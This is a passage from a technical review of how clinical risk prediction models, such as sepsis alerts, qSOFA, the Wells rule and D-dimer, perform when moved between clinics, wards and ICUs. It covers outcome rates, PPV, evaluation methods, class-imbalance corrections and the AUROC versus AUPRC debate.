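The first experiments used the models trained in Boston and kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements. Compared with keeping a random quarter, keeping measurements spread across the 48 hours reduced log loss by 0.043 for R3 but only 0.007 for R2. In another experiment, deleting the final 12 hours of measurements increased log loss by 0.032 for R3 and 0.007 for R2, compared with deleting the same number at random. Each comparison held the number of measurements constant, so the models with testing patterns were far more sensitive to when measurements were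 taken. A 12-hour gap before the prediction might only reflect a broken data connection, but it gives R3 inputs that would have been rare in its training data.

Pike then trained models on complete eICU records and tested them on reduced ones. The table shows how much adding testing patterns changed log loss, in thousandths. A negative number means that R3 had a lower log loss than R2.

| Records used for testing | Models unchanged | Recalibrated | Retrained on similar records |
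|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4.0 | – | – |
| Half the measurements kept | −0.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| A quarter kept | +5.0 | −0.2 | −4.1 |
| Final 12 hours removed | +18.0 | +7.8 | – |

The testing pattern gave almost no benefit when half the measurements were removed, and it made predictions worse when three-quarters were removed. Retraining the models on records thinned in the same way restored the benefit in both cases. The sparse records therefore still contained a useful testing pattern, but it differed from the one the original models were trained on.

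Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing how the model weighs its inputs, recovered part of the benefit when half the measurements remained. When a quarter remained, it left R3 and R2 about equal, and when the final 12 hours were missing, R3 still did worse than R2. When tested on complete records, the R3 model retrained on a quarter of the measurements had a log loss 0.018 higher than the one trained on complete records. A model retrained for a ward with infrequent measurements may therefore not suit the same hospital's ICU.

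Pike also blended the predictions of the Boston R2 and R3 models, using 10,909 other eICU patients to choose the weights. The blend did better than recalibrating R3 alone, and its advantage grew as measurements became scarcer. The weight on R3 fell from 0.50 with complete records to 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. A hospital with some local data could use this method to rely on the testing pattern only as far as it helps there.

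The experiments imitate a ward only imperfectly. If an ICU charts vital signs hourly, keeping a quarter of the readings leaves six a day, which matches some of the wards described earlier, but ward nurses don't skip readings at random. Deleting measurements also removes information about the patient's condition, so not all of the lost accuracy comes from the change in pattern.

### Moves between clinic, ward and ICU

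Nearly all of this evidence concerns moves between ICUs or between hospitals, except for the Memphis comparison, which moved models between a ward and an ICU. Testing patterns usually helped there, even though lactate testing was about 11 times as common in the ICU, probably because the two units belonged to the same health system and shared some habits. The comparison covers only that health system and one outcome, and only 265 of the ICU patients received a vasopressor. Its results are a reason to evaluate testing patterns as inputs before rejecting them, but not to assume that they will transfer between a ward and an ICU elsewhere.

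No study appears to have directly tested moving a model that uses the pattern of testing between a clinic and a hospital. Agniel and colleagues had data from both, but they pooled the patients instead of training in one setting and testing in the other. A model would probably do worse after such a move, for two reasons. The number of tests in a clinic depends partly on the doctor's concern and partly on whether the patient books an appointment. The time scales also differ greatly. A ward patient who has a blood panel every morning has more panels in a week than many clinic patients have in a year, so a clinic model that counts tests over the past year would predict extreme risk for a patient on an ordinary hospital stay. A hospital model that counts tests over the past 24 hours would find none for most clinic patients.

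### Comparing models with and without the pattern

Developers and deployers can find out whether the testing pattern helps before they commit to it:

1. List every input that depends on when or how often staff measure. Counts, gaps and missing indicators are obvious, but minimum and maximum values belong on the list too, because they change with the number of readings. Compare each input's distribution in the two settings.
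2. Build one model with the testing-pattern inputs and one without, keeping trajectories in both. For a regression, add the version that uses the pattern in training and discards it afterwards.
3. Test the models on patients from the original setting who were not in the training data. This gives the most that the pattern is likely to add.
4. Thin those patients' records to match the new setting's measurement routine, not at random. Recalculate all the inputs and test again without retraining. If the model with the pattern loses much more accuracy than the other, it depends on the old schedule.
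5. Retrain both models on thinned records and repeat the comparison.
6. Run all the versions on past records from the new setting and compare log loss, AUROC and calibration. If the new setting includes several hospitals or units, check each one separately.

Thinning works only when a model moves to a setting with fewer measurements, so step 6 requires real ICU records for a ward model that will be used in an ICU. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't build a second version, but it can ask the vendor which inputs depend on staff behaviour and run steps 4 and 6 on the model as supplied.

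The choice between a model with the testing pattern and one without it should depend on their results in the new setting. In Pike's study, a developer who looked only at the Boston hospital would have chosen R3, even though its 175 extra inputs brought no clear benefit at the eICU hospitals. If the two versions perform about equally in the new setting, the one without the testing pattern is safer, because a change in the nurses' schedule or the laboratory's hours is less likely to make it less accurate.

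## Rare outcomes, repeated predictions and false alarms

A model can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new setting but produce many more false alarms. When the outcome is rarer, more patients don't have it, so more can trigger a false alarm. The outcome rate varies between settings and depends on whether an evaluation counts patients, stays or individual predictions.

### Outcome rates in clinics, wards and ICUs

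*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (Yu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) counted sepsis and deaths in 70,034 ward stays at a St. Louis hospital. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 34,098 ICU patients in Boston. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets that range from population surveys to ICU blood tests. The table also includes two of the sepsis rates that Dutta and colleagues found at Mass General Brigham.

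| Outcome | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | US adults in a health survey | 4.0% |
| Obstructed heart arteries | Danish patients with new chest pain | 11.1% |
| Sepsis | Emergency visits that ended without admission | 0.3% |
| Sepsis | Ward stays, St. Louis | 3.1% |
| Sepsis | Emergency visits that led to a hospital stay | 10.0% |
| Death in hospital | Ward stays, St. Louis | 1.3% |
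| Death within 90 days | ICU patients, Boston | 17% |
| Death within 48 hours | Patient-days in one ICU | 4.6% |
| Low blood sugar | ICU blood sugar readings | 1.85% |

Death was much more common among ICU patients than ward patients, although the ICU figure also covers a longer period. The St. Louis sepsis rate is lower than the 10.0% at Mass General Brigham partly because Yu and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis on admission or had recently received antibiotics. When a model is tested on predicting only new cases, the outcome rate is lower than when cases already under treatment also count.

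The last two rows count days and readings instead of patients, which makes the outcome look rarer. The 48-hour death model ran once a day, so each death produced about two positive days. On that assumption, a rate of 4.6% positive days among 61,203 patient-days corresponds to about 1,400 deaths among the ICU's 9,786 patients, or 14%.

### How the outcome rate determines PPV

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 3% of patients have the outcome. Of 10,000 patients, 300 have it, and 240 of them trigger an alert. Of the 9,700 without it, 10% also trigger an alert, which adds 970 false alarms. The PPV is 240 ÷ (240 + 970), or 20%. In general:

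PPV = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

| Outcome rate | True alerts per 10,000 | False alerts per 10,000 | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 3% | 240 | 970 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.3% | 24 | 997 | 2.4% | 42 |

The number of false alerts hardly changes between the last two rows, but the number of true alerts falls by 90%. To keep a PPV of 20% at an outcome rate of 0.3%, the model would need a specificity of about 99% with the same sensitivity.

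The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but they can change along with the outcome rate. At Tufts Medicine, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by patients over 69. If the overall sensitivity (62%) and specificity (87.6%) held in both groups, the PPV would be about 3% in the younger group and 27% in the older one. The actual PPVs were 22.9% and 13.7%. Among patients without sepsis, the younger group almost never reached the alert threshold, whereas about a third of the older group did. The formula is therefore good for a first estimate, but a deployer has to measure sensitivity and specificity again in the new setting.

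### A ward model replayed hour by hour

Yu and colleagues provide an early example of how performance changes when a model runs repeatedly. They first tested their model with one prediction per stay, made six hours before onset for patients with sepsis and at a time that depended on the length of the stay for the others. The model's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for NEWS2.

Staff on a real ward would not know either of those times in advance, so the researchers also ran the model on each hour of 17,441 stays that they had kept out of training, 2,387,482 patient-hours in total. They left out hours when an alert would have been pointless, such as when the patient was already taking antibiotics. A stay counted as positive if the score ever crossed the threshold.

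The model flagged 388 of the 557 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 69.7%. It also flagged 3,144 stays without sepsis, so the PPV was 11.0%, or about eight false alarms for each true one. The researchers had chosen the threshold using the test with one prediction per stay, to maximise the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity. The F1 score was 0.35 in that test, but the published counts give 0.19 for the replay. A threshold chosen for one prediction per stay can be too low when the model makes a prediction every hour, because each prediction can raise a false alarm.

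In 143 of the 388 correctly flagged stays that make up the 11.0%, sepsis began more than 48 hours after the first alert, when staff might have forgotten or dismissed the warning. Counting only the 245 stays in which it began within 48 hours lowers the figure to 6.9% of all flagged stays. Some of the false alarms, however, were for patients who did need attention. Within 48 hours of the first alert, 29.1% of flagged patients had sepsis, died, moved to the ICU, went on a ventilator or had a test or treatment for suspected infection. The most common of these events was a culture, which staff took from 23.9% of flagged patients. Staff take cultures when they suspect an infection, so having one taken doesn't confirm that a patient was infected.

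Sepsis is far rarer when counted by hour than by stay. If an alert counts as correct only in the six hours before onset, the 557 stays with sepsis contain at most 3,342 positive hours, or 0.14% of all patient-hours, compared with 3.2% of stays. The average stay lasted 137 hours, so the hourly rate is roughly the rate per stay multiplied by 6 ÷ 137. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity per hour, the PPV would be 1.1%, and an average patient without sepsis would set off about 14 false alerts.

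### The same sepsis model scored per stay and per prediction

Evaluations of sepsis models usually score each encounter once (encounter-level evaluation), according to *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025). Prediction-level evaluation checks every prediction against what happens within its time horizon. Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the Epic Sepsis Model, using the same 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

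For the encounter-level score, they took the highest prediction from each stay, but for patients with sepsis they counted only the eight hours before onset. For the prediction-level score, they started two hours after admission. Every hour, they took the highest prediction from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this analysis with alerts muted for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare staff repeated alerts.

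| | Per stay | Per prediction | Per prediction, with muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% | – |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 | – |

An invented example with two patients shows how the two methods can differ so much. One patient develops sepsis 60 hours after admission. The hourly score is above the threshold from hour 5 to hour 14 and again from hour 56 to hour 59. The other patient never develops sepsis, but the score is above the threshold for six hours of a 30-hour stay. Counted per stay, there is one true alert and one false alert, so the PPV is 50%. Counted per prediction with an eight-hour horizon, there are four true alerts and 16 false ones, so the PPV is 20%. The model also misses the four hours from 52 to 55, when it should have alerted because sepsis was within eight hours.

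Taking each patient's highest score favours the model because it counts a long run of false alerts as a single error and, for patients with sepsis, ignores false alerts from earlier in the stay. Short stays among patients without sepsis also favour it. Their whole stay was searched, but half of them left within 4.7 hours, so many had less time to reach a high score than the eight hours allowed for patients with sepsis. On a ward where patients without sepsis stay for days, the same model would probably flag more of them at least once.

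The gap at Tufts was unusually large. In the four-system validation by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour horizon. Tufts used the version without local training, which may explain part of the difference, and the method of analysis may explain some of it as well. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. This gives a model no credit for scoring patients higher early in the stay, which an analysis pooling all hours would reward because 72.4% of sepsis cases at Tufts began in the first 12 hours.

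Muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53, which is close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis silenced the alerts that would have come closer to onset. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. Many muted periods would therefore have started just before most sepsis began. For example, an alert nine hours before onset is false under an eight-hour horizon, and it silences the software until one hour before onset. But staff have still been warned, and they may already be watching the patient. The AUROC therefore probably understates how much muted alerts can help patients, although it does show that a hospital should test a model with its muting rule switched on.

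Scoring each prediction separately has other limitations. The result depends on the horizon, because an alert that comes an hour too early counts as false even if it helps. Patients with long stays contribute more predictions, so they influence the result more. The twentieth alert for a patient counts as much as the first, although staff may dismiss it in seconds. Prediction-level figures also don't show how many patients with sepsis the model ever flagged, or how early. At Tufts, the median warning time was two hours among the patients the model flagged. A deployer needs the encounter-level sensitivity to know how many cases the model would find, and the number of alerts per day to know how much work it would create.

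Published PPVs are hard to compare for the same reason. Papareddy and colleagues list a PPV of about 27% for TREWS, a sepsis system used at five US hospitals, and about 109 alerts per true case for the original Epic model. Readers need to know whether each figure counts patients or alerts before concluding that one system is better.

### Balancing the training data

When an outcome is rare, many developers make it more common in the training data, which is called correcting class imbalance. Random undersampling discards patients without the outcome until the two groups are equal, and random oversampling duplicates patients who have it. SMOTE creates artificial patients with the outcome by mixing the values of similar real ones. Developers can also leave the data unchanged and give patients with the outcome more weight during training.

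These methods change the predicted risks in a predictable way. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and a developer keeps all 300 but only 300 of the other 9,700. Among any group of similar patients, the number with sepsis stays the same while the number without it falls to about one in 32, so the odds of sepsis in the training data are about 32 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 1% gets a prediction of 25%, a risk of 3% becomes 50%, and a risk of 10% becomes 78%. The ranking of patients by risk doesn't change, so there is no reason to expect a better AUROC.

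van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios. They measured the calibration intercept, which is the correction that the log-odds of the predictions need in order to be right on average. Without resampling it was close to zero. With resampling it was −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the outcome, and −2.1 or lower when 10% did. The argument about odds predicts −4.6 and −2.2. Resampling never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it because it threw away data.

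They also used real data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. A model trained on the original data found about 30% of the cancers when it flagged women with a predicted risk above 50%. Resampling raised this sensitivity to between 69% and 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the proportion of tumours in the training data that were malignant, had a similar effect without distorting the predicted risks. A 50% threshold is seldom sensible for a rare outcome, and changing it requires no retraining.

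Later studies extended the finding beyond logistic regression. Carriero and colleagues tested six kinds of algorithm in simulations, and in every scenario the models without a correction had equal or better calibration. The corrections had mixed effects on ranking. When 2% of patients had the outcome, every correction improved AUROC for support vector machines and random forests and worsened it for three other algorithms. Adjusting the average risk afterwards removed much of the calibration error but could not fix predictions that were too extreme or too moderate. In their ICU example, every corrected model overestimated the risk of death.

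Andersen and colleagues repeated the comparison on their ten real datasets, which cover 605,842 patients. AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and calibration usually got worse. The exception for AUROC was a model that predicted low blood sugar in the ICU. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The study tested only resampling that made the groups equal in size, so milder resampling might do less damage.

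The main dissent is Liu's *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. SMOTE added only 0.009 to the average gap between predicted and observed risk, and Liu judged that its gains in ranking usually outweighed this. Undersampling did far more harm, raising the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 in the dataset with 70 negative cases for each positive one. Recalibration after training removed the damage with almost no loss of AUROC.

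Liu and the earlier studies both found that undersampling distorts risks and that recalibration helps, but they differ on whether SMOTE improves ranking. The clinical evidence is broader and shows no general gain. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, cites a comparison of 1,566 models on four health databases in which random oversampling and undersampling generally didn't raise the AUROC either. None of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE that it surveyed reported calibration, so a developer who relied on them would not have seen the distorted risks.

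Weighting patients has much the same effect as duplicating them. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a bedside model with an outcome rate of 4.4%. Its developers rejected oversampling because it would distort the outcome rate, but they gave each positive case about 22 times the weight of a negative one. This raises the predicted odds about as much as including each positive case 22 times would, unless later calibration removes the shift. A deployer should ask a vendor about weighting as well as resampling, and about any recalibration done afterwards to correct for the outcome rate.

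### Is AUPRC better for rare outcomes?

People argue for AUPRC because AUROC doesn't depend on the outcome rate. A model can have an AUROC of 0.86 and still produce six false alarms for each true one, as one did at Tufts. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the common view that AUROC can mislead when positive cases are very rare and that AUPRC is more informative because it focuses on those cases.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that the two measures weight ranking errors differently. To calculate AUROC, one can take each patient with the outcome, find the share of patients without it who scored higher, average those shares and subtract the result from 1. AUPRC uses the same shares but divides each by the proportion of all patients who scored higher than the patient with the outcome. Few patients have very high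 scores, so this division makes errors at the top of the ranking count for much more.

Suppose a model ranks 100 patients, two of whom have sepsis, and places those two at positions 2 and 51. A developer can move either of them up by one place.

| Ranks of the two patients with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 51 | 0.745 | 0.270 |
| 1 and 51 | 0.750 | 0.520 |
| 2 and 50 | 0.750 | 0.270 |

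Both changes raise the AUROC by the same amount, but the change at the top nearly doubles the AUPRC, while the change in the middle barely affects it. AUPRC therefore suits tasks where staff can act on only a few top-ranked patients and false alarms are a serious problem. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed cases are the greater harm, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. A ward sepsis alert shares features with both kinds of task, since staff see only the highest scores but a missed case can be fatal.

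They also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the outcome is more common. In a simulation with outcome rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in one version made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets the effect was mild, but it grew with the difference in outcome rates. Similarly, if developers of a hospital-wide model choose the version with the best overall AUPRC, they may get one that works better in the ICU and worse on the wards, where the outcome is rarer.

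AUPRC is also a poor basis for comparing settings because its baseline is the outcome rate. One model in the study by Andersen and colleagues predicted survival among patients with sepsis, with an AUPRC of 0.97 but an AUROC of only 0.70. Because 92.6% of the patients survived, random guessing would have achieved an AUPRC of about 0.93.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. In their view, it measures ranking and was never meant to show whether a model is useful. They object that AUPRC mixes ranking with usefulness and ignores patients whom the model correctly does not flag. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures for its own purpose, keeping the share of false alarms below a fixed limit. A hospital with such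 a limit can check the PPV directly at its planned threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend judging usefulness with a measure such as net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true alerts after weighting them by how much harm each does. Suppose a hospital would accept up to nine false alarms to find one case of sepsis. Each false alarm then counts as one-ninth of a true alert. With the encounter-level counts from Tufts, the net benefit is (650 − 3,830 ÷ 9) ÷ 31,951, or about seven cases per 1,000 stays. If the hospital would accept only four false alarms per case, the net benefit is negative and the hospital would do better without the alerts. The acceptable ratio has to match the unit being counted. Staff who would accept nine unnecessary patient assessments to find one case might accept far more than nine repeat alerts that they can dismiss at a glance.

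## Why accuracy changes between settings

A rarer outcome lowers a model's PPV but doesn't in itself change its AUROC. However, the AUROC often changes when a model moves between an emergency department, a ward and an ICU. The new patients may differ less from one another, treatment may alter what a measurement means, doctors may already have sorted the patients, or the outcome may be recorded differently.

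### One sepsis model in three kinds of unit

Dutta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They followed the locally trained Epic Sepsis Model at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024, without changing it. For every score, they recorded the patient's unit type and whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs.

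The model's task differed between patients admitted through the emergency department and those admitted directly. Sepsis began a median of 2.9 hours after arrival in the first group and 35 hours in the second. Early in a stay, the model often detects an illness that the patient arrived with, but later it has to predict a new one. An unfamiliar hospital can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the model was trained on patients from the same health system.

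The researchers also scored each stay once under three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the research definition that the model was trained on. US hospitals use SEP-1 for quality reporting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to count cases.

| Type of encounter | Sepsis-3 rate | AUROC, Sepsis-3 | AUROC, SEP-1 | AUROC, ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit without admission | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
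| Admission through the emergency department | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Direct admission | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admission after planned surgery | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All encounters | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the overall AUROC of 0.89 is higher than the AUROC for any of the three groups of admitted patients. In the published counts, emergency visits without admission, most of which ended with the patient going home, make up 70% of the encounters without sepsis but only 6% of those with it. About two-thirds of the pairs behind the overall AUROC therefore compare an admitted patient who had sepsis with an emergency patient who did not have sepsis and was not admitted. These pairs raise the overall AUROC because they are easy to rank, but they do not occur on a ward.

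Accuracy also fell as urgency rose. Triage nurses sort emergency patients by urgency, and the AUROC was 0.95 for less urgent patients, 0.88 for urgent, 0.86 for emergent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. Across these four levels, the sepsis rate rose from 0.1% to 18.2%.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call risk compression. Emergency department patients have conditions ranging from sprained ankles to septic shock, so many are plainly at low risk. In an ICU, nearly every patient has abnormal vital signs or a failing organ, so the model has to rank patients whose risks are all raised and close together.

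### Does a narrower range of risk explain the fall?

The explanation is mathematically plausible. Suppose a model's predicted risks are correct and that, among patients without sepsis, the log-odds of those risks (the natural logarithm of the odds) follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. At any log-odds x, there are eˣ patients with sepsis for each patient without it. The distribution for patients with sepsis is therefore proportional to the original normal curve multiplied by eˣ, which gives another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean s² higher.

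Now take one random patient from each group. The difference between their log-odds has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(s² ÷ s√2) = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The table shows the values of s that reproduce the three published AUROCs. The last column compares a patient at the 97.5th percentile of patients without sepsis with one at the 2.5th.

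| Unit | AUROC | Value of s that fits | Ratio of the odds of sepsis, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.90 | 1.8 | about 1,160 |
| Ward | 0.82 | 1.3 | about 160 |
| ICU | 0.76 | 1.0 | about 50 |

A perfectly correct model would therefore lose this much accuracy if the range of risk narrowed from about 1,160-fold to 50-fold. But the calculation doesn't show that a narrower range caused the drop, because the values of s were chosen to match the AUROCs, and some value of s matches any AUROC above 0.5. The AUROC could have fallen by the same amount if ICU treatment had made the model's inputs less informative. The gradient across triage levels doesn't show which explanation is right either, because the most urgent patients also get treatment soonest.

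### Vital signs under treatment

In an ICU, a patient's blood pressure may be normal only because a vasopressor is raising it. A model trained on ward data would associate the same reading with good health.

Suppose systolic pressure is 100 mmHg or lower in 60% of ward patients who die and 10% of those who survive. As a yes-or-no predictor, low pressure has an AUROC of 0.75, the average of its sensitivity (60%) and specificity (90%). In an ICU with otherwise identical patients, vasopressors raise two-thirds of the low pressures above 100, both in patients who die and in those who survive. Now only 20% of the patients who die and 3.3% of the survivors have low pressure. The AUROC falls to 0.58 because of the treatment, not because the patients are more alike. If the input were "low pressure or on a vasopressor", the AUROC would return to 0.75.

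The bedside score qSOFA illustrates the problem. It gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more a minute, and reduced consciousness. A score of two or three in a patient with suspected infection is a prompt to consider sepsis. In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) developed qSOFA using records from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals and tested how well it predicted death in hospital. They compared it with SOFA, a longer score that grades the failure of six organ systems.

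| | Outside the ICU | In the ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with suspected infection | 66,522 | 7,932 |
| Deaths in hospital | 3% | 16% |
| AUROC of age, sex, race and long-term illness | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| AUROC with qSOFA added | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| AUROC with SOFA added | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The widely quoted fall in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66 is for qSOFA combined with the background factors in the third row, which alone predicted less accurately in the ICU. qSOFA added 0.12 to the AUROC of these factors outside the ICU and 0.08 inside it, while SOFA added 0.10 outside and 0.16 inside.

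Seymour and colleagues think organ support probably explains why qSOFA is weak in the ICU. Treatment there can change all three of its items, since ventilators set the breathing rate, sedatives reduce consciousness and vasopressors raise blood pressure. SOFA accounts for some treatment by giving points for vasopressors according to the drug and dose, and by scoring blood oxygen relative to the oxygen the patient is receiving. More complete records also helped SOFA in the ICU. Outside the ICU, bilirubin was missing in 62% of encounters and the oxygen measure in 74%, and the researchers treated missing values as normal.

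The fall in accuracy varies between health systems. In Kaiser Permanente's Californian hospitals, a model using qSOFA and the background factors had an AUROC of 0.78 outside the ICU and 0.72 inside it.

Later studies tested qSOFA without the background factors, as staff use it at the bedside. *Performance of the quick Sequential (sepsis-related) Organ Failure Assessment score* (Song, Sin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 23 studies of 146,551 infected patients outside the ICU and found an AUROC of 0.74 for death. A score of two or more identified only 51% of the patients who died. For ICUs, *Sepsis* (Salomão, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of 182 units in Australia and New Zealand in which the AUROC was 0.61 for qSOFA and 0.75 for SOFA.

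Lo, Leung and colleagues (2019) found no clear difference in accuracy between settings in *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*, their review of 27 studies that reported deaths in hospital. AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 (median 0.68). However, some of the studies included patients without infections, and definitions of reduced consciousness varied, which could hide a difference between settings. Seymour and colleagues used the same definitions inside and outside the ICU, so their comparison is stronger evidence.

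A score can also lose accuracy when almost every patient reaches the threshold. In *Comparison of qSOFA score, SOFA score, and SIRS criteria*, a study of surgical intermediate and intensive care, qSOFA was positive in 92.7% of 1,734 encounters with suspected infection. It was positive for all 163 patients who died, but also for 92% of those who survived. Its AUROC was 0.59.

### Patients whom doctors have already selected

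Some of the lost accuracy appears before ICU treatment starts. *Mortality and detailed characteristics of pre-ICU qSOFA-negative patients with suspected sepsis* examined 185 patients who were later admitted to an ICU, using their worst vital signs before admission. The AUROC of qSOFA for death was 0.51, no better than chance. Of the patients with a positive score, 30% died, compared with 23% of those with a negative score. Only six patients with a negative score died, so the estimate is imprecise.

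The selection of patients for intensive care is a likely reason that a risk score's accuracy differs between the ward and the ICU. Suppose doctors admit patients to the ICU whenever they judge the risk of death to be about 30%, for any reason. Patients with a high score are admitted because of their vital signs, while patients with a low score are admitted only if something else is alarming, such as a scan or the doctor's impression. Admitted patients then have similar risks whatever their scores, so the score is a poor predictor of which of them will die, although it may work well among everyone on the ward.

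The same process could explain why the background factors predicted less accurately in the ICU in the Pennsylvania data. Ages varied almost as much inside the ICU (standard deviation 17 years) as outside it (20 years), and the median amount of long-term illness was the same. But a healthy 30-year-old usually enters an ICU only with a very severe acute illness, so being young is a weaker sign of low risk there.

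Family doctors also select which patients they refer to hospital. Hospitals commonly use the Wells rule to decide who needs an ultrasound scan for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. The rule gives one point for each of eight findings, such as active cancer, recent major surgery or a swollen calf, and subtracts two points if another diagnosis is at least as likely.

In 2005, Oudega, Hoes and Moons tested the rule on patients in family practice. According to *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), 12% of the patients whom the rule classed as low risk had a thrombosis. Doctors often combine the rule with D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of broken-down clot, but 2.9% of patients with a low score and a normal D-dimer still had a thrombosis. AAFP reports that the researchers called for a separate rule for primary care. The rule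 may have performed poorly because the patients were different, or because family doctors and hospital specialists may judge the item about alternative diagnoses differently.

*Excluding deep vein thrombosis safely in primary care* describes a rule built for primary care patients. Only 0.7% of its lowest-risk group had a thrombosis, and not sending that group to hospital would cut referrals by 23%. Its advantage over the Wells rule looked smaller when *Comparing the diagnostic performance of 2 clinical decision rules* (2011) tested both on about 1,000 primary care patients. The Wells rule missed a thrombosis in seven of the 447 patients it cleared (1.6%), and the new rule in seven of 495 (1.4%). The earlier 2.9% may not be comparable with these rates, because AAFP describes it as a share of the patients who had a thrombosis. Seven cases are also too few to rule out a true rate of about 3%.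 The Wells rule is therefore a weaker example of failure in a new setting than the 2005 result suggests.

Evidence on pulmonary embolism (clots in the lungs) shows more clearly how selection changes a predictor. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) combined individual records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies.

| Setting | Patients with suspected embolism | Share who had one | Median D-dimer without embolism (ng/ml) | Median D-dimer with embolism (ng/ml) |
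|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care, self-referred | 12,612 | 7% | 328 | 2,234 |
| Primary care | 3,174 | 9% | 440 | 3,260 |
| Hospital, referred by a doctor | 17,052 | 20% | 606 | 2,750 |
| Already in hospital or a nursing home | 2,410 | 24% | 1,000 | 3,195 |

Among patients without an embolism, the median D-dimer was three times as high in those already in hospital or a nursing home as in those who had referred themselves. Surgery, immobility and cancer all raise D-dimer, and they were about twice as common in the hospital and nursing-home group. With the conventional limit of 500 ng/ml, most self-referred patients without an embolism would test negative, but about three-quarters of hospital and nursing-home patients without one would test positive. Sensitivity stayed above 90% for every rule in every setting, but specificity was lower where embolism was more common, which is consistent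 with these differences in D-dimer.

Where a disease is more common, a model can become much less safe for ruling it out, even if its sensitivity doesn't fall. Among the patients cleared by the PERC checklist, 1.1% of those who were self-referred had a missed pulmonary embolism, compared with 6.0% of those who were referred, although sensitivity was slightly higher in the referred group. Most of the increase came from the higher rate of embolism. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at the values measured in self-referred patients, a rise in that rate from 7% to 20% would increase the share of missed cases among cleared patients from about 1.4% to 4.6%.

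### When settings count the outcome differently

The results at Mass General Brigham depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. Among patients admitted after planned surgery, the AUROC was 0.91 under SEP-1 and 0.60 under ASE. The model did better for surgical admissions than for emergency admissions under SEP-1, but worse under ASE.

Some sepsis definitions are rarely met in certain settings. Of the 135,163 emergency visits without admission, 374 met Sepsis-3 but only six met ASE, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction. A patient who leaves within hours has little chance of meeting the antibiotic requirement. An AUROC of 0.98 based on six cases is very weak evidence of how well the model performs for such patients.

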